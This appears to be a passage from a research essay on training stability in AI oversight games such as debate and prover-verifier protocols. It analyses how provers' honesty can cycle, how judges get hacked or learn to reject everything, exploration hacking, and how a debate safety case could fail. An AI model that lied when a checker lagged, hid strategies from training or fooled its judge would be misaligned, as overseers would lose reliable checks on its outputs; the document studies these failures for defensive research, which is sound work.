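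The extra speed lets the critic commit so heavily to nitpicking that it is slow to change strategy. To act as a follower, it has to reach its best reply before the prover moves again, which it could do by restarting each time from a version that still hunts occasionally.

Hammond and Adam-Day describe what a proper leader's update involves. Let the leader have parameters $x$ and loss $f$, and the follower parameters $y$ and loss $g$. The leader should follow the gradient of its loss with the follower's reaction included:

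$$\nabla_x f - \nabla_{xy}\, g\,\big(\nabla_{yy}\, g\big)^{-1}\nabla_y f .$$

The second term estimates how the follower will respond to a small change in $x$ and how that response will affect the leader's objective. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2020 result by Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, who showed that such updates converge with high probability if the leader's learning rate becomes vanishingly small compared with the follower's. The guarantee is local, so it applies only if training starts near an equilibrium.

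The formula also requires the inverse of $\nabla_{yy}\,g$, the curvature of the follower's loss. In the nitpicking game this inverse does not exist, because the critic's payoff is linear in $q$ and the curvature is therefore zero. In a large network the inverse may exist in principle, but Hammond and Adam-Day call the calculation intractable. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) needs less computation because it replaces the inverse with a learning rate, but it can fail to converge. Blending LOLA with an older method, LookAhead, restores local convergence to stable points.

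In a zero-sum game the leader can skip the second term, which vanishes because $f = -g$ and $\nabla_y g$ is zero once the follower has reached its best reply. A debate prover can therefore use its ordinary gradient, provided that the critic has reached its best reply. In practice this means several critic updates for each prover update. If all updates take the same compute, training with five critic updates per prover update takes three times as much compute as one-for-one training with the same number of prover updates.

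It also means giving up some of the benefits of a shared network, because when one model plays both roles, every extra update to the critic also changes the prover. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) compared shared and separate weights in a cooperative system in which one role searches for documents and the other answers from them. The shared version did slightly better early in training, but the separate version overtook it and the gap kept growing. They attribute the separate version's advantage to less interference between the roles' objectives.

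### Who should lead when the judge is learning

Having the prover commit first works well for debate against a fixed judge, but it can make a prover-verifier game fail. Anil and colleagues proved that with this order, reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable way of checking answers. They call the failure "flood-the-zone" because the prover's best strategy is to tell the verifier nothing.

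Their toy problem shows why. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to identify it. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer 1, whatever the input. It can send a proof of 1 only when the input is 1, a proof of 0 only when the input is 0, and a blank message at any time. Both players' losses are logarithmic, so the prover's loss is the negative log of the probability that the verifier assigns to 1.

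If the prover always sends blanks, the verifier gives each answer a probability of one half, and the prover's average loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the prover instead sends a proof for half of the 1s, its loss on those inputs is zero, but an input that comes with a blank is now probably 0. The verifier therefore lowers its probability of 1 after a blank to one third, and the prover's average loss rises to 0.82. If the prover proves every 1, only 0s produce blanks, so the verifier gives 1 a probability of zero after a blank and the prover's loss becomes infinite. A prover that foresees how the verifier will react therefore sends only blanks.

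A short-sighted prover instead treats the verifier's current response to blanks as fixed, so sending a proof of 1 is always an improvement, and gradient descent leads to the honest protocol. To prove this, Anil and colleagues give the verifier a much higher learning rate, so that it converges before the prover has moved far. In both cases the verifier adapts to a slow prover, and the outcome depends on whether the prover's gradient includes the verifier's reaction, which is the second term in the formula above. That term doesn't vanish here because the game isn't zero-sum, since both players do better when the verifier outputs 1 for an input of 1.

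In the orders that always work, the verifier commits to a strategy first and sees the problem afterwards. If it saw the problem first, it could always give that problem's answer without learning to check anything. Once the verifier has committed to a sound way of checking, the prover's best reply is to supply valid proofs. This suggests that in a game with a prover, a critic and a learning judge, the judge should commit first, the prover second and the critic last.

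Anil and colleagues didn't train in that order, because the leader's gradient was too hard to compute. They used ordinary alternating updates, with five verifier updates per prover update on the toy problem. On the image task they started with one-for-one updates and gave the prover up to 15 steps at a time once the verifier was doing well. To check afterwards whether the verifier could have led, they froze it and kept training the prover against it. They also optimised the prover's messages directly to make the verifier answer yes. On the image task, 99% of the verifier's yes answers were still correct when the messages were optimised this way. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero.

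The image verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. They don't say whether the fluctuations followed a cycle, but they warn that using such a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behavior.

### Alternating rounds

Kirchner and colleagues trained in rounds, each time training the verifier first and then the helpful and sneaky provers against it. This gave each player time to adapt, but it differs from leadership, where the leader takes only a small step before the follower adapts again. If the players of the nitpicking game took turns playing a full best reply, they would cycle from an honest prover to a nitpicking critic, a lying prover, a hunting critic and back to an honest prover. Kirchner and colleagues reduced this risk by also training the verifier on solutions from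 earlier provers.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. These trends look more like lasting progress on both sides, as in the nine rounds of attack and defense in Go, than like a cycle. But the developer assigned the roles, so neither prover could switch between honesty and lying, and only the sneaky prover's tricks and the verifier's defenses could have cycled.

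Hammond and Adam-Day found that verifier-first equilibria in this game are guaranteed to be sound only under restrictions, such as a prover that never randomises. Without them, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. Their own protocol, nip, lets the verifier question the prover over several messages. It also scores both players by the verifier's worst case instead of its average, and with that change, valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads.

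This only moves the difficulty to training, as they acknowledge. Their experiments used none of the leader-follower updates. In one experiment, GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers had to decide whether a program met its specification. In each of eight rounds, the researchers retrained both from scratch on all the transcripts so far. The nip verifier was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. This result is evidence that the protocol helps, but it doesn't test the convergence theory.

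### Prover-estimator debate

The clearest justification for leadership comes from the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The players break that subclaim down in the same way, until they reach something a human can judge directly.

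This removes the advantage of hiding an error where nobody can find it. Suppose a prover claims that a large number is prime, divides the possible factors into $q$ ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both players can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. In the original recursive debate, the critic had to choose a range that contained one. Here, if exactly one range contains a factor, the estimator can say that each claim has a $1/q$ chance of being false. The prover can't tell which estimate is wrong either, so it can't exploit the estimator.

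An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion still holds when the estimator assigns every part a small probability of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number $\rho$. If each subclaim has probability at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. A majority verdict has $\rho = 4$ if two thirds of the studies support it, and an argument with ten parts that must all hold has $\rho = 10$. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined this condition with conditional probabilities, and the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong.

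The prover leads because Brown-Cohen and colleagues can construct the estimator that defeats a dishonest prover only once that prover's strategy is fixed. They construct it from repeated calls to the prover, correcting the estimates wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. An honest prover with a stable argument can safely commit first because it does well against every estimator, however powerful.

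For an argument $d$ levels deep, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions. Against any prover there is also an estimator that holds its average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. Since a prover that is often wrong earns less than an honest one would, it can't be close to an equilibrium. If suitable arguments exist for all but a small share of questions, and the players are within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of a prover-leading equilibrium, the prover answers more than $1 - 5\epsilon$ of questions correctly.

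Unlike the nitpicking game, this protocol therefore makes honesty the leader's best choice. But it requires great precision. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an honest prover earns about $1/256$, or 0.004, while the final round can be worth up to 1. To guarantee 95% accuracy, training must bring both players within about 0.00004 of their best payoffs. An estimator that is off by one percentage point in the last round can give the prover 0.01, more than twice what it earns for a correct answer.

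The theorems give no method for reaching such an equilibrium. The proof constructs its estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because each correction uses the true answers. The procedure shows that a good enough estimator exists and bounds its size, but each additional subclaim per level multiplies that bound by about eight. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates per prover update, so that the prover learns from debates against something close to a best reply. They assume that a standard method will then converge. One attempt to train models with this protocol has failed.

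### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also write that a developer can tell whether training succeeded from the prover's expected payoff. This would be very useful, since it doesn't require knowing any answers. Rearranging the bound gives

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \ge \rho^{d+1}(V - \eta),$$

where $V$ is the prover's payoff against an estimator that holds it as low as possible. A payoff close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ would then mean that nearly all answers are correct. A payoff well below it would mean that the prover is doing badly or that the questions have no suitable arguments.

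During training, however, the developer observes the payoff against the current estimator, which is never below $V$. A low payoff is therefore a reliable sign of a problem. A high payoff may mean that the prover is honest, or that it is exploiting the mistakes of an estimator that has fallen behind. In a cycle, the payoff can be even less informative. In the nitpicking game, for example, the payoff is the same when honesty is at its highest and at its lowest.

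The test becomes much stronger if the developer freezes the prover and trains new estimators against it until they stop improving. If the payoff stays high, the new estimators have failed to exploit the prover. This doesn't guarantee that no estimator can, because training may not find the best one, just as KataGo's years of self-play did not find the cyclic attack.

### When only the judge learns

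Another way to avoid two learners chasing each other is to train only one. An August 2026 experiment did this with an image game modeled on the digit experiment in "AI safety via debate". The judge, a small network, classified each picture from four of its 36 cells. The players had no parameters. For each image, a program sampled possible moves, worked out the players' best play against the current judge, and showed the judge the result. The judge then took one gradient step toward the true label.

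The experimenters argue that this loop can't cycle. Let $\theta$ be the judge's parameters, $s_\theta(x)$ the play selected on image $x$, and $\ell$ the judge's loss. Training then minimises

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta, s_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the true label. The gradient step treats the selected play as fixed. But the players choose from a finite set of moves, so a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never changes their choice, and the step follows the true gradient of $F$ almost everywhere. The loop is therefore descent on a single function, with no second learner to chase.

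This argument does not cover the case where the players switch to a different play. $F$ can then jump, and the gradient does not predict the jump. A judge could cross the boundary where the players switch, receive a much worse play, step back, and repeat. Its parameters would hardly change while the players' claims flipped between true and false, much as happens with the prover that follows a leading critic.

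Averaging over many images makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove the problem. As $\theta$ moves, some images are always crossing a boundary, and the gradient step leaves out the combined effect of their jumps on $F$. With many parameters, the resulting steps need not follow the slope of any function, so in principle they could rotate. The experimenters reported no stability problems, so the effect was probably small in these games.

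The more important assumption is that the players' moves depend only on the current judge. Trained networks have their own parameters $\phi$, which reflect the judges and opponents they were trained against earlier. The judge's loss then depends on both $\theta$ and $\phi$, and the players update $\phi$ to win, not to reduce that loss, so training is again a game rather than descent on a single function. It remains a game even if the judge is frozen, because the prover and critic still learn against each other.

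*my personal research agenda version 1*, an earlier essay that describes a similar image game, reports training two networks to play tic-tac-toe with simultaneous updates by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training was unstable and produced worse players than any other method tried. Tic-tac-toe has very few positions and its rules decide the winner without error, so a fallible judge can't have caused the instability.

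Training the judge made it much harder to exploit in the image game. With a frozen judge, debate chose the right answer 5 to 23 percentage points more often than a single player choosing its own evidence, depending on the dataset. With trained judges, which had learned what misleading evidence looks like, a critic added little further help and this advantage almost disappeared. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the prover's answer, the single player was right 94.4% of the time and the best version of debate 94.1%.

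### Judges that learn to say no

A judge can also converge steadily on a useless policy. In one version of the image game, the experimenters trained the judge only to say whether the prover's answer was correct. The judge's loss fell steadily throughout training, but the prover's accuracy collapsed. With ten of the 13 judges, accuracy ended at about 10%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. If the prover guesses at random, a judge that always rejects its answer is right 90% of the time, and the prover then has no incentive to improve. This is probably what happened, and more stable updates wouldn't have fixed it.

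Hammond and Adam-Day saw a milder version in their code experiments. Verifiers in debate and verifiers trained alone accepted too few programs at first. Training made this worse because it kept only the transcripts in which the verifier had guessed correctly. The researchers reduced the collapse by replacing the verifier's guess with the true label in a gradually changing share of transcripts. This also improved every protocol's worst-case performance.

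In Park and colleagues' search system, the answering model may decline to answer if the evidence looks insufficient, and the searching model earns a reward only if the answering model accepts the evidence. An overcautious answering model therefore denies the searching model its reward even when the evidence is good. To counter this, Park and colleagues added irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence, so that the answering model trained on difficult but answerable cases. Without the added documents, average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 44.6%.

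Both remedies use known answers, as does every learning judge described here. For questions that nobody can answer, a developer would have to train the judge on questions with known answers and hope that its standards carry over. A prover that can tell the two kinds apart could then be honest on the questions with known answers and lie on the others.

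## How to detect cycling, and what one checkpoint can show

During self-play, developers usually track the players' win rates against each other, and sometimes a rating for each checkpoint. Both measures can stay level while honesty rises and falls. Kenton and colleagues note that both players can still be changing when the self-play win rate is stable. In the nitpicking game, where honesty swings between 90% and 23%, the prover wins exactly 62% of its games at all four turning points of the cycle.

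### Why ratings fail

Suppose three checkpoints form a ring: B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 70% of the time. If a match against itself counts as 50%, each checkpoint's average win rate is (50 + 70 + 30)/3 = 50%. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle when each player's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. All three checkpoints therefore get the same rating, which predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing. Each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and more games won't correct the error.

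With a different schedule of matches, the same ring can look like rapid progress. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* shows that when players beat one another in a circle, their ratings depend on who plays whom. If each new checkpoint plays only its predecessor and wins 70% of the time, its rating is $400\log_{10}(7/3)$, or about 147 points, above its predecessor's. After three laps of the ring, the rating has risen by about 1,325 points. By the Elo formula, the newest checkpoint should beat the original 99.95% of the time, even though the two are the same player.

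Balduzzi and colleagues also give a test for whether Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates. For any three players, the test adds up the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The ratings can match every win rate only if this sum is zero for every trio. In the 70% ring it is about 2.54 in natural logarithms, and with 200 games per pair the standard error is only about 0.27. But 20 checkpoints contain 1,140 trios, and chance alone would put about 57 of them more than two standard errors from zero, so a few apparent rings in a large table are weak evidence of cycling.

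### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table shows how players from different checkpoints perform against each other. The table below gives the prover's win rate for each pairing of players from the four turning points of the nitpicking game. The diagonal from top left to bottom right is ordinary self-play.

| | Prover 1 (90% honest) | Prover 2 (60% honest) | Prover 3 (23% honest) | Prover 4 (60% honest) |
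|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 (hunts 30%) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Critic 2 (hunts 5%) | 55% | 62% | 71% | 62% |
| Critic 3 (hunts 30%) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Critic 4 (hunts 68%) | 73% | 62% | 48% | 62% |

Kenton and colleagues read such a table by holding one player fixed. The critic is the same along each row, so rising numbers mean the prover is improving. Falling numbers down a column mean the critic is improving, because the prover is the same throughout. Here, the prover's win rate against critic 4 falls from 73% to 48% and then recovers, although the self-play win rate stays at 62%.

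Critics 1 and 3 can't distinguish any of the provers, so a developer who tested every prover against a single reference critic might see no difference between them. The table also doesn't show which prover is honest. Prover 1 looks best against critic 4, and prover 3 looks best against critic 2.

A developer can isolate the part of the table that ratings miss by subtracting what the row and column averages explain. Balduzzi and colleagues do this for agents and tasks, which are two different kinds of player, like provers and critics. In this example, every row and column averages between 60% and 63%, so almost the whole pattern remains. A large remainder means that results depend on the pairing, but it is evidence of cycling only if the same pattern returns as training goes on.

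*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes a measure that compares whole groups of checkpoints. Each side chooses the best mixture of checkpoints from its own group, and the equilibrium score shows which group is stronger. In the 70% ring, every checkpoint beats its predecessor, but the checkpoints from any complete lap, taken as a group, tie with those from the next lap.

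The main burden is the number of games. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which tested badminton-playing agents this way, used 200 rallies per cell. That gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way when the win rate is near 50%. At that precision, testing 20 provers against 20 critics takes 80,000 debates. The developer can save some work by having each prover answer the questions once and reusing those answers with every critic. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 9,600 games per cell. Ananda Kumar ran 2,000 card games for each of 190 pairs, but a card game takes far less compute than a debate between language models.

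### Training a fresh opponent against a frozen player

Stored opponents reveal only the weaknesses they exploit. A more demanding test freezes one player and trains a new opponent solely to beat it. Since the frozen player no longer adapts, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The new opponent's gain over the equilibrium value estimates the frozen player's exploitability.

The estimate is a lower bound, because training may miss the best attack. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested the method on two small games where they could compute exploitability exactly. Neural-network opponents found 86% to 97% of the true value. In chess, they could exploit an AlphaZero-style program trained for 50,000 batches, but not one trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the new opponent lost every game and so had nothing to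 learn from, and they don't take its failure as proof that the later program was sound.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by first training their adversary against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. They switched to stronger versions as the adversary began to win. Their first adversary, which beat KataGo without search, used only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget.

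Ordinary matches against strong players are a poor substitute for testing against an exploiter. Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium poker program against a badly flawed one, and the near-equilibrium program won only 30% of what a perfect exploiter could have won. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing, but it doesn't necessarily punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock.

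The method also works on language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a bargaining game. After about 50 steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by misstating which player's hand was stronger. When the frozen opponent had been trained to cooperate but punish greed, the new model learned to cooperate.

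To detect cycling, a developer has to test how well new opponents can exploit checkpoints from different points in the run. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The new opponents' average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against an early checkpoint to about 0.25 against later ones, so self-play was making the program harder to exploit. If the program had been cycling, the opponents' reward would have repeatedly risen again.

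The developer also has to test both players. For the four checkpoints in the table above, perfect fresh opponents would raise their own win rates above the equilibrium value by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Checkpoint | Prover's honesty | Fresh critic's gain | Fresh prover's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 60% | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 23% | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 4 | 60% | 0 | 15 | 15 |

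Provers 2 and 4 pass the test perfectly in the middle of a cycle, so only testing the critic shows that the players are not at equilibrium. If training each fresh opponent takes 5% of the original run's compute, testing both players at ten checkpoints takes as much compute as the original run.

A successful attack may expose a flaw in the judge rather than in the prover. For example, the fresh critic gains 9 points against the mostly honest prover 1 by nitpicking. The developer can distinguish the two cases on questions with known answers, by checking whether the prover's answers were wrong or correct when the critic won.

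Estimating how exploitable a model is takes less work when the opponent has only a few options. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models on variants of matching pennies. It used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to score that action, so that chance patterns didn't count as weaknesses. Without a randomising tool, the six models let the opponent gain between 16% and 56% over its equilibrium payoff. With the tool, the estimated gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 was slightly below zero, but the data were still consistent with a true gain of up to 14%. In an oversight game, a developer could choose from a set of stored critics in the same way, but this would miss any attack that none of those critics uses.

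### Measuring honesty, and repeating the run

None of these tests measures honesty itself. To measure it, a developer needs to test the model at many checkpoints on questions that have known answers and are never used in training. With 1,000 questions, a measured honesty rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Results should be reported separately for each subject, since a fall in one can hide a rise in another. Accuracy also depends on ability, so it might stay flat while a model becomes more capable but less honest.

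The developer needs to test the critic separately, on a mix of correct answers and answers with planted errors. This could give early warning of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, because the critic would lose its ability to find errors while the prover was still honest. But planted errors may be easier to find than the lies a prover would choose, and a prover may recognise the test questions.

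Repeated runs with different random seeds help show whether a result is a property of the game or an accident of one run. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, two of eight runs of the cooperative method ended in a greedy equilibrium, an outcome that someone who ran it only once could easily have missed. Each run's curve should be plotted separately, because averaging can hide cycling. If eight runs of the nitpicking game were at random points in the cycle, their average honesty would typically stay within about 9 percentage points of 60%, and the swings in each run would almost disappear from the average.

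The training schedule can also make behavior oscillate without any strategy cycling. One of Ananda Kumar's training runs used a learning rate that fell and rose about three and a half times, and any behavior that responds to the learning rate could follow the same rhythm. If the developer changes the schedule and the period of the oscillation changes with it, the schedule is probably the cause.

### Which cycle lengths are visible

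A developer who saves checkpoints too rarely can miss a cycle or misread its length. If the honesty rate repeats every 100 steps and the developer saves every 100 steps, every checkpoint has the same honesty rate. If the developer saves every 90 steps, the same cycle seems to take 900 steps. To measure a regular cycle, the developer needs more than two checkpoints per period, and a few extra checkpoints at irregular intervals help rule out false periods.

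The length of the run limits how slow a detectable cycle can be. A single fall and recovery could be a coincidence, so two complete cycles are a reasonable minimum. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, the detectable cycles are those that take between about 10% and 50% of the run. Slower cycles look like trends. This is a problem in the nitpicking game, where cycling slows sharply as the judge approaches the quality at which it stops.

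Cross-play can also miss a long cycle if it only pairs checkpoints from nearby points in training. Kenton and colleagues, who saw no clear cycling, matched each player with opponents from 5% of training earlier and later. With 20 checkpoints, this takes 58 cells instead of 400. But in a long cycle, each player keeps moving toward whatever beats its current opponent, so through almost all of the cycle, a later prover does better against the current critic than a slightly earlier prover does. Comparing neighboring checkpoints would therefore show steady progress on both sides. Only comparisons across a large part of the cycle would show that an old weakness had returned.

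The difference between neighboring checkpoints can also be too small to measure. If the nitpicking game took the entire run to complete one cycle, provers 5% of the run apart would differ by less than 2 points on average against the current critic. At 200 games per cell, noise would hide that difference. It would be better to use the same total number of games on a few pairings of distant checkpoints, with many games each.

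### Five patterns that look alike

On a short curve, a fall in honesty could be part of several different patterns. The table gives the observation that best identifies each.

| Pattern | Honesty over a longer run | Identifying observation |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Falls and returns, with swings of similar size | Old weaknesses return, and fresh opponents keep finding large gains |
| Damped oscillation | Falls and returns, with shrinking swings | Fresh opponents' gains also shrink from lap to lap |
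| Noise | Moves irregularly | Repeated tests of one checkpoint, or separate runs, vary just as much |
| Plateau | Stays level | Neither player changes in wide cross-play comparisons |
| Judge hacking | Falls and doesn't return | Reward rises while the judge's verdicts match the known answers less often |

A plateau in the prover's honesty is easy to confuse with the top of a cycle, where honesty is also level for a while. The critic's behavior distinguishes them, because in the nitpicking game the critic is moving quickly away from hunting when the prover's honesty peaks. If honesty is flat but the critic's performance on planted errors is falling, training hasn't settled.

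The developer has to compare several peaks to distinguish a cycle from a damped oscillation. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) gives the mathematics for players close to a resting point. If the eigenvalues there are $-a \pm bi$, each lap takes time $2\pi/b$ and multiplies the distance from that point by $e^{-2\pi a/b}$. In the forgetting game this factor is about one half, so a swing of 30 points shrinks to 15 and then to 7 or 8. In a real run, random variation in the updates keeps disturbing the players, so the oscillation may never disappear.

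Berard and colleagues also looked for rotation directly. They drew a straight line from a network's early parameters to its late ones and calculated the angle between this line and the direction in which both players' gradients would move the parameters. Near the resting point, a direction along the line indicates attraction, and a direction at right angles to it indicates rotation. They found substantial rotation in GANs trained on three datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs. Language models in oversight games would be harder to test, because reinforcement learning provides only noisy estimates of these gradients.

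Judge hacking can resemble the falling half of a cycle. The clearest case in Kenton and colleagues' work is their baseline without a critic, where a cycle between two players was impossible. As the prover's reward rose, its accuracy fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the correct answers, as measured by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for chance.

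When the game has a critic, stored checkpoints can help distinguish cycling from a prover that has learned to fool the judge whatever the critic does. In the nitpicking game, the mostly dishonest prover 3 wins 71% of its games against critic 2 but only 48% against critic 4, so a critic that looks for lies is still effective. A prover that could fool the judge regardless of the critic would beat every stored critic. If a prover does beat them all, the next test should be a newly trained critic, since the stored ones may never have learned the right objection.

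### What the debate safety case assumes

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might work for 12 hours in an offline datacentre and send out a paper before the developers reset the datacentre. The safety argument requires low error rates at equilibrium and during use, and it also requires that the remaining errors be too few to cause serious harm.

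Buhl and colleagues divide the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium into three parts. Models of a realistic size that can play the equilibrium must exist, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium must be approximately global. They hope to prove that suitable models exist.

A cycle can produce the proposed evidence of convergence, which is diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs. The players' rewards may show no upward trend, and most outputs can look reasonable while the prover is honest. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about this approach, Pfau suggests changing a model's weights slightly to test whether performance that "appears converged" is robust. That could expose a fragile solution, but if the opponent stays fixed, it can't show how the two players would change in response to each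 other.

Training can stop at a point that is not a local equilibrium. Berard and colleagues found that GANs settled at points where the generator could have reduced its loss if the discriminator had been held fixed, but the discriminator's reaction kept the generator there. So even if a flat curve shows that both players have stopped changing, one of them might still be able to improve if the other were held fixed.

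The evidence that the equilibrium is global is weaker still. Algorithms can efficiently solve leader-follower games with a small table of payoffs, but a debate between neural networks has no such table. Buhl and colleagues consider the main remaining risk to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They call this judgment "mostly a hunch" and have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

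One of their proposed tests for exploration hacking would also help detect cycling. The developer freezes the prover and continues to train the critic. If the prover's reward falls by a large amount, the prover had not reached equilibrium. Provers 2 and 4 in the nitpicking game would pass this test, so to catch a cycle the developer should also freeze the critic and train the prover.

The claim that errors are rare at equilibrium is about the game, so cycling doesn't make it false, but the claim doesn't apply to a policy far from equilibrium.

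Cycling more directly undermines the claim about errors during use, because the continued training meant to keep the agent honest would favor lying during part of each cycle.

Cycling also makes it harder to calculate how much harm the errors can do. Suppose sabotage takes 30 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session with an average error rate of 1%. The developer would expect 10 errors per session. But if the rate cycles between 0.2% and 4%, some sessions will have about 2 errors and others about 40, which is more than sabotage requires.

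Repeated checking has the same weakness. In the sketch, a version of the model trained as a checker debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose the checker passes a bad paper 10% of the time in one half of its cycle and 90% in the other. If the developer assumes independent checks with an average pass rate of 50%, the chance that a bad paper passes five checks is about 3%. But all five checks use the checker in the same state, so the true chance, averaged over the cycle, is about 30%.

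Buhl and colleagues write that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and list as an open question whether training reliably reaches equilibrium.

### What a frozen checkpoint can support

Freezing the model stops the cycle, since its policy can no longer move toward dishonesty. The developer can then measure the model's error rate without knowing whether training converged. If the developer checks 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the error rate on questions of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the developer picked this checkpoint because it scored best among many, they need new questions for the final measurement, because the best score is partly luck.

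This evidence covers only questions that someone can check and that resemble those the model will face. The equilibrium argument was supposed to extend it to other questions. Without that argument, the best available evidence on those questions is that fresh critics still can't beat the frozen prover after serious training. This is evidence of honesty only to the extent that the judge can recognise a valid objection and the critics could have found one.

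Freezing also gives up the protection that continued training was meant to provide when new kinds of question appear. A developer could keep training a separate copy and release each new checkpoint only after it passes the same tests. Each one would need testing because, in a cycle, one checkpoint being honest is not evidence that the next will be.

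## What recorded training runs show

Few research groups have trained language models in an oversight game and published how the players changed during training. Most of them were studying whether the game makes answers more accurate, but their accuracy curves also give some evidence about cycling. One group also looked for cycling directly.

### Debate on competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published the most informative of these experiments in August 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both prover and critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The prover's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. In this run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one prover with the same judge but no critic, and another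 directly on the correct answers.

| Source of the prover's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. But these figures come from the best part of each run, and a prover whose honesty rose and fell could also have a good peak. What happened after the peak matters more for cycling. Accuracy declined as training continued without a critic, but with debate it leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A prover that began to lie about these problems would have given wrong final answers, so the plateau is fairly direct evidence against large swings in honesty.

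The published curve combines four debate runs and smooths them with a rolling average, and either step could hide a cycle. If the four runs cycled out of step, their average would typically swing about half as much as each run. A rolling average spanning one full cycle would remove the swing completely, and one spanning half a cycle would remove about a third of it. Kenton and colleagues checked the debate runs separately and found similar dynamics in each, with about as much variation between them as between baseline runs with different random seeds. So combining the runs probably didn't hide a large, slow cycle, though smoothing could have hidden a fast one.

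The researchers also played checkpoints against each other. Later provers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics did better against a fixed prover only until about 25%. After those points, neither player improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

The comparisons covered only players within 5% of training of each other. In a slow cycle, neighboring checkpoints seem to make steady progress, so the finding that progress stopped is evidence against some slow cycles. If the players had been in a cycle as large as the one in the nitpicking game, with each lap taking a fifth of the run, the prover from 5% later in training would have beaten a given critic about 11 percentage points more often, on average, than the prover from 5% earlier. Progress of that size, continuing to the end of training, would have been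 hard to miss. A cycle that took the whole run would have been too slow to show up.

Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline rate to keep two-player training stable. This may have prevented cycling or only slowed it down. In the game $xy$, a cycle takes four times as many steps when the step size is a quarter as large. If debate training behaves similarly, a cycle that would have taken a quarter of the run at the baseline rate would have taken the whole run at the lower rate.

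### Why honest answers kept winning

The critic's behavior may help explain why accuracy held up. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the prover had skipped and to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. The critic learned the same behavior whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution.

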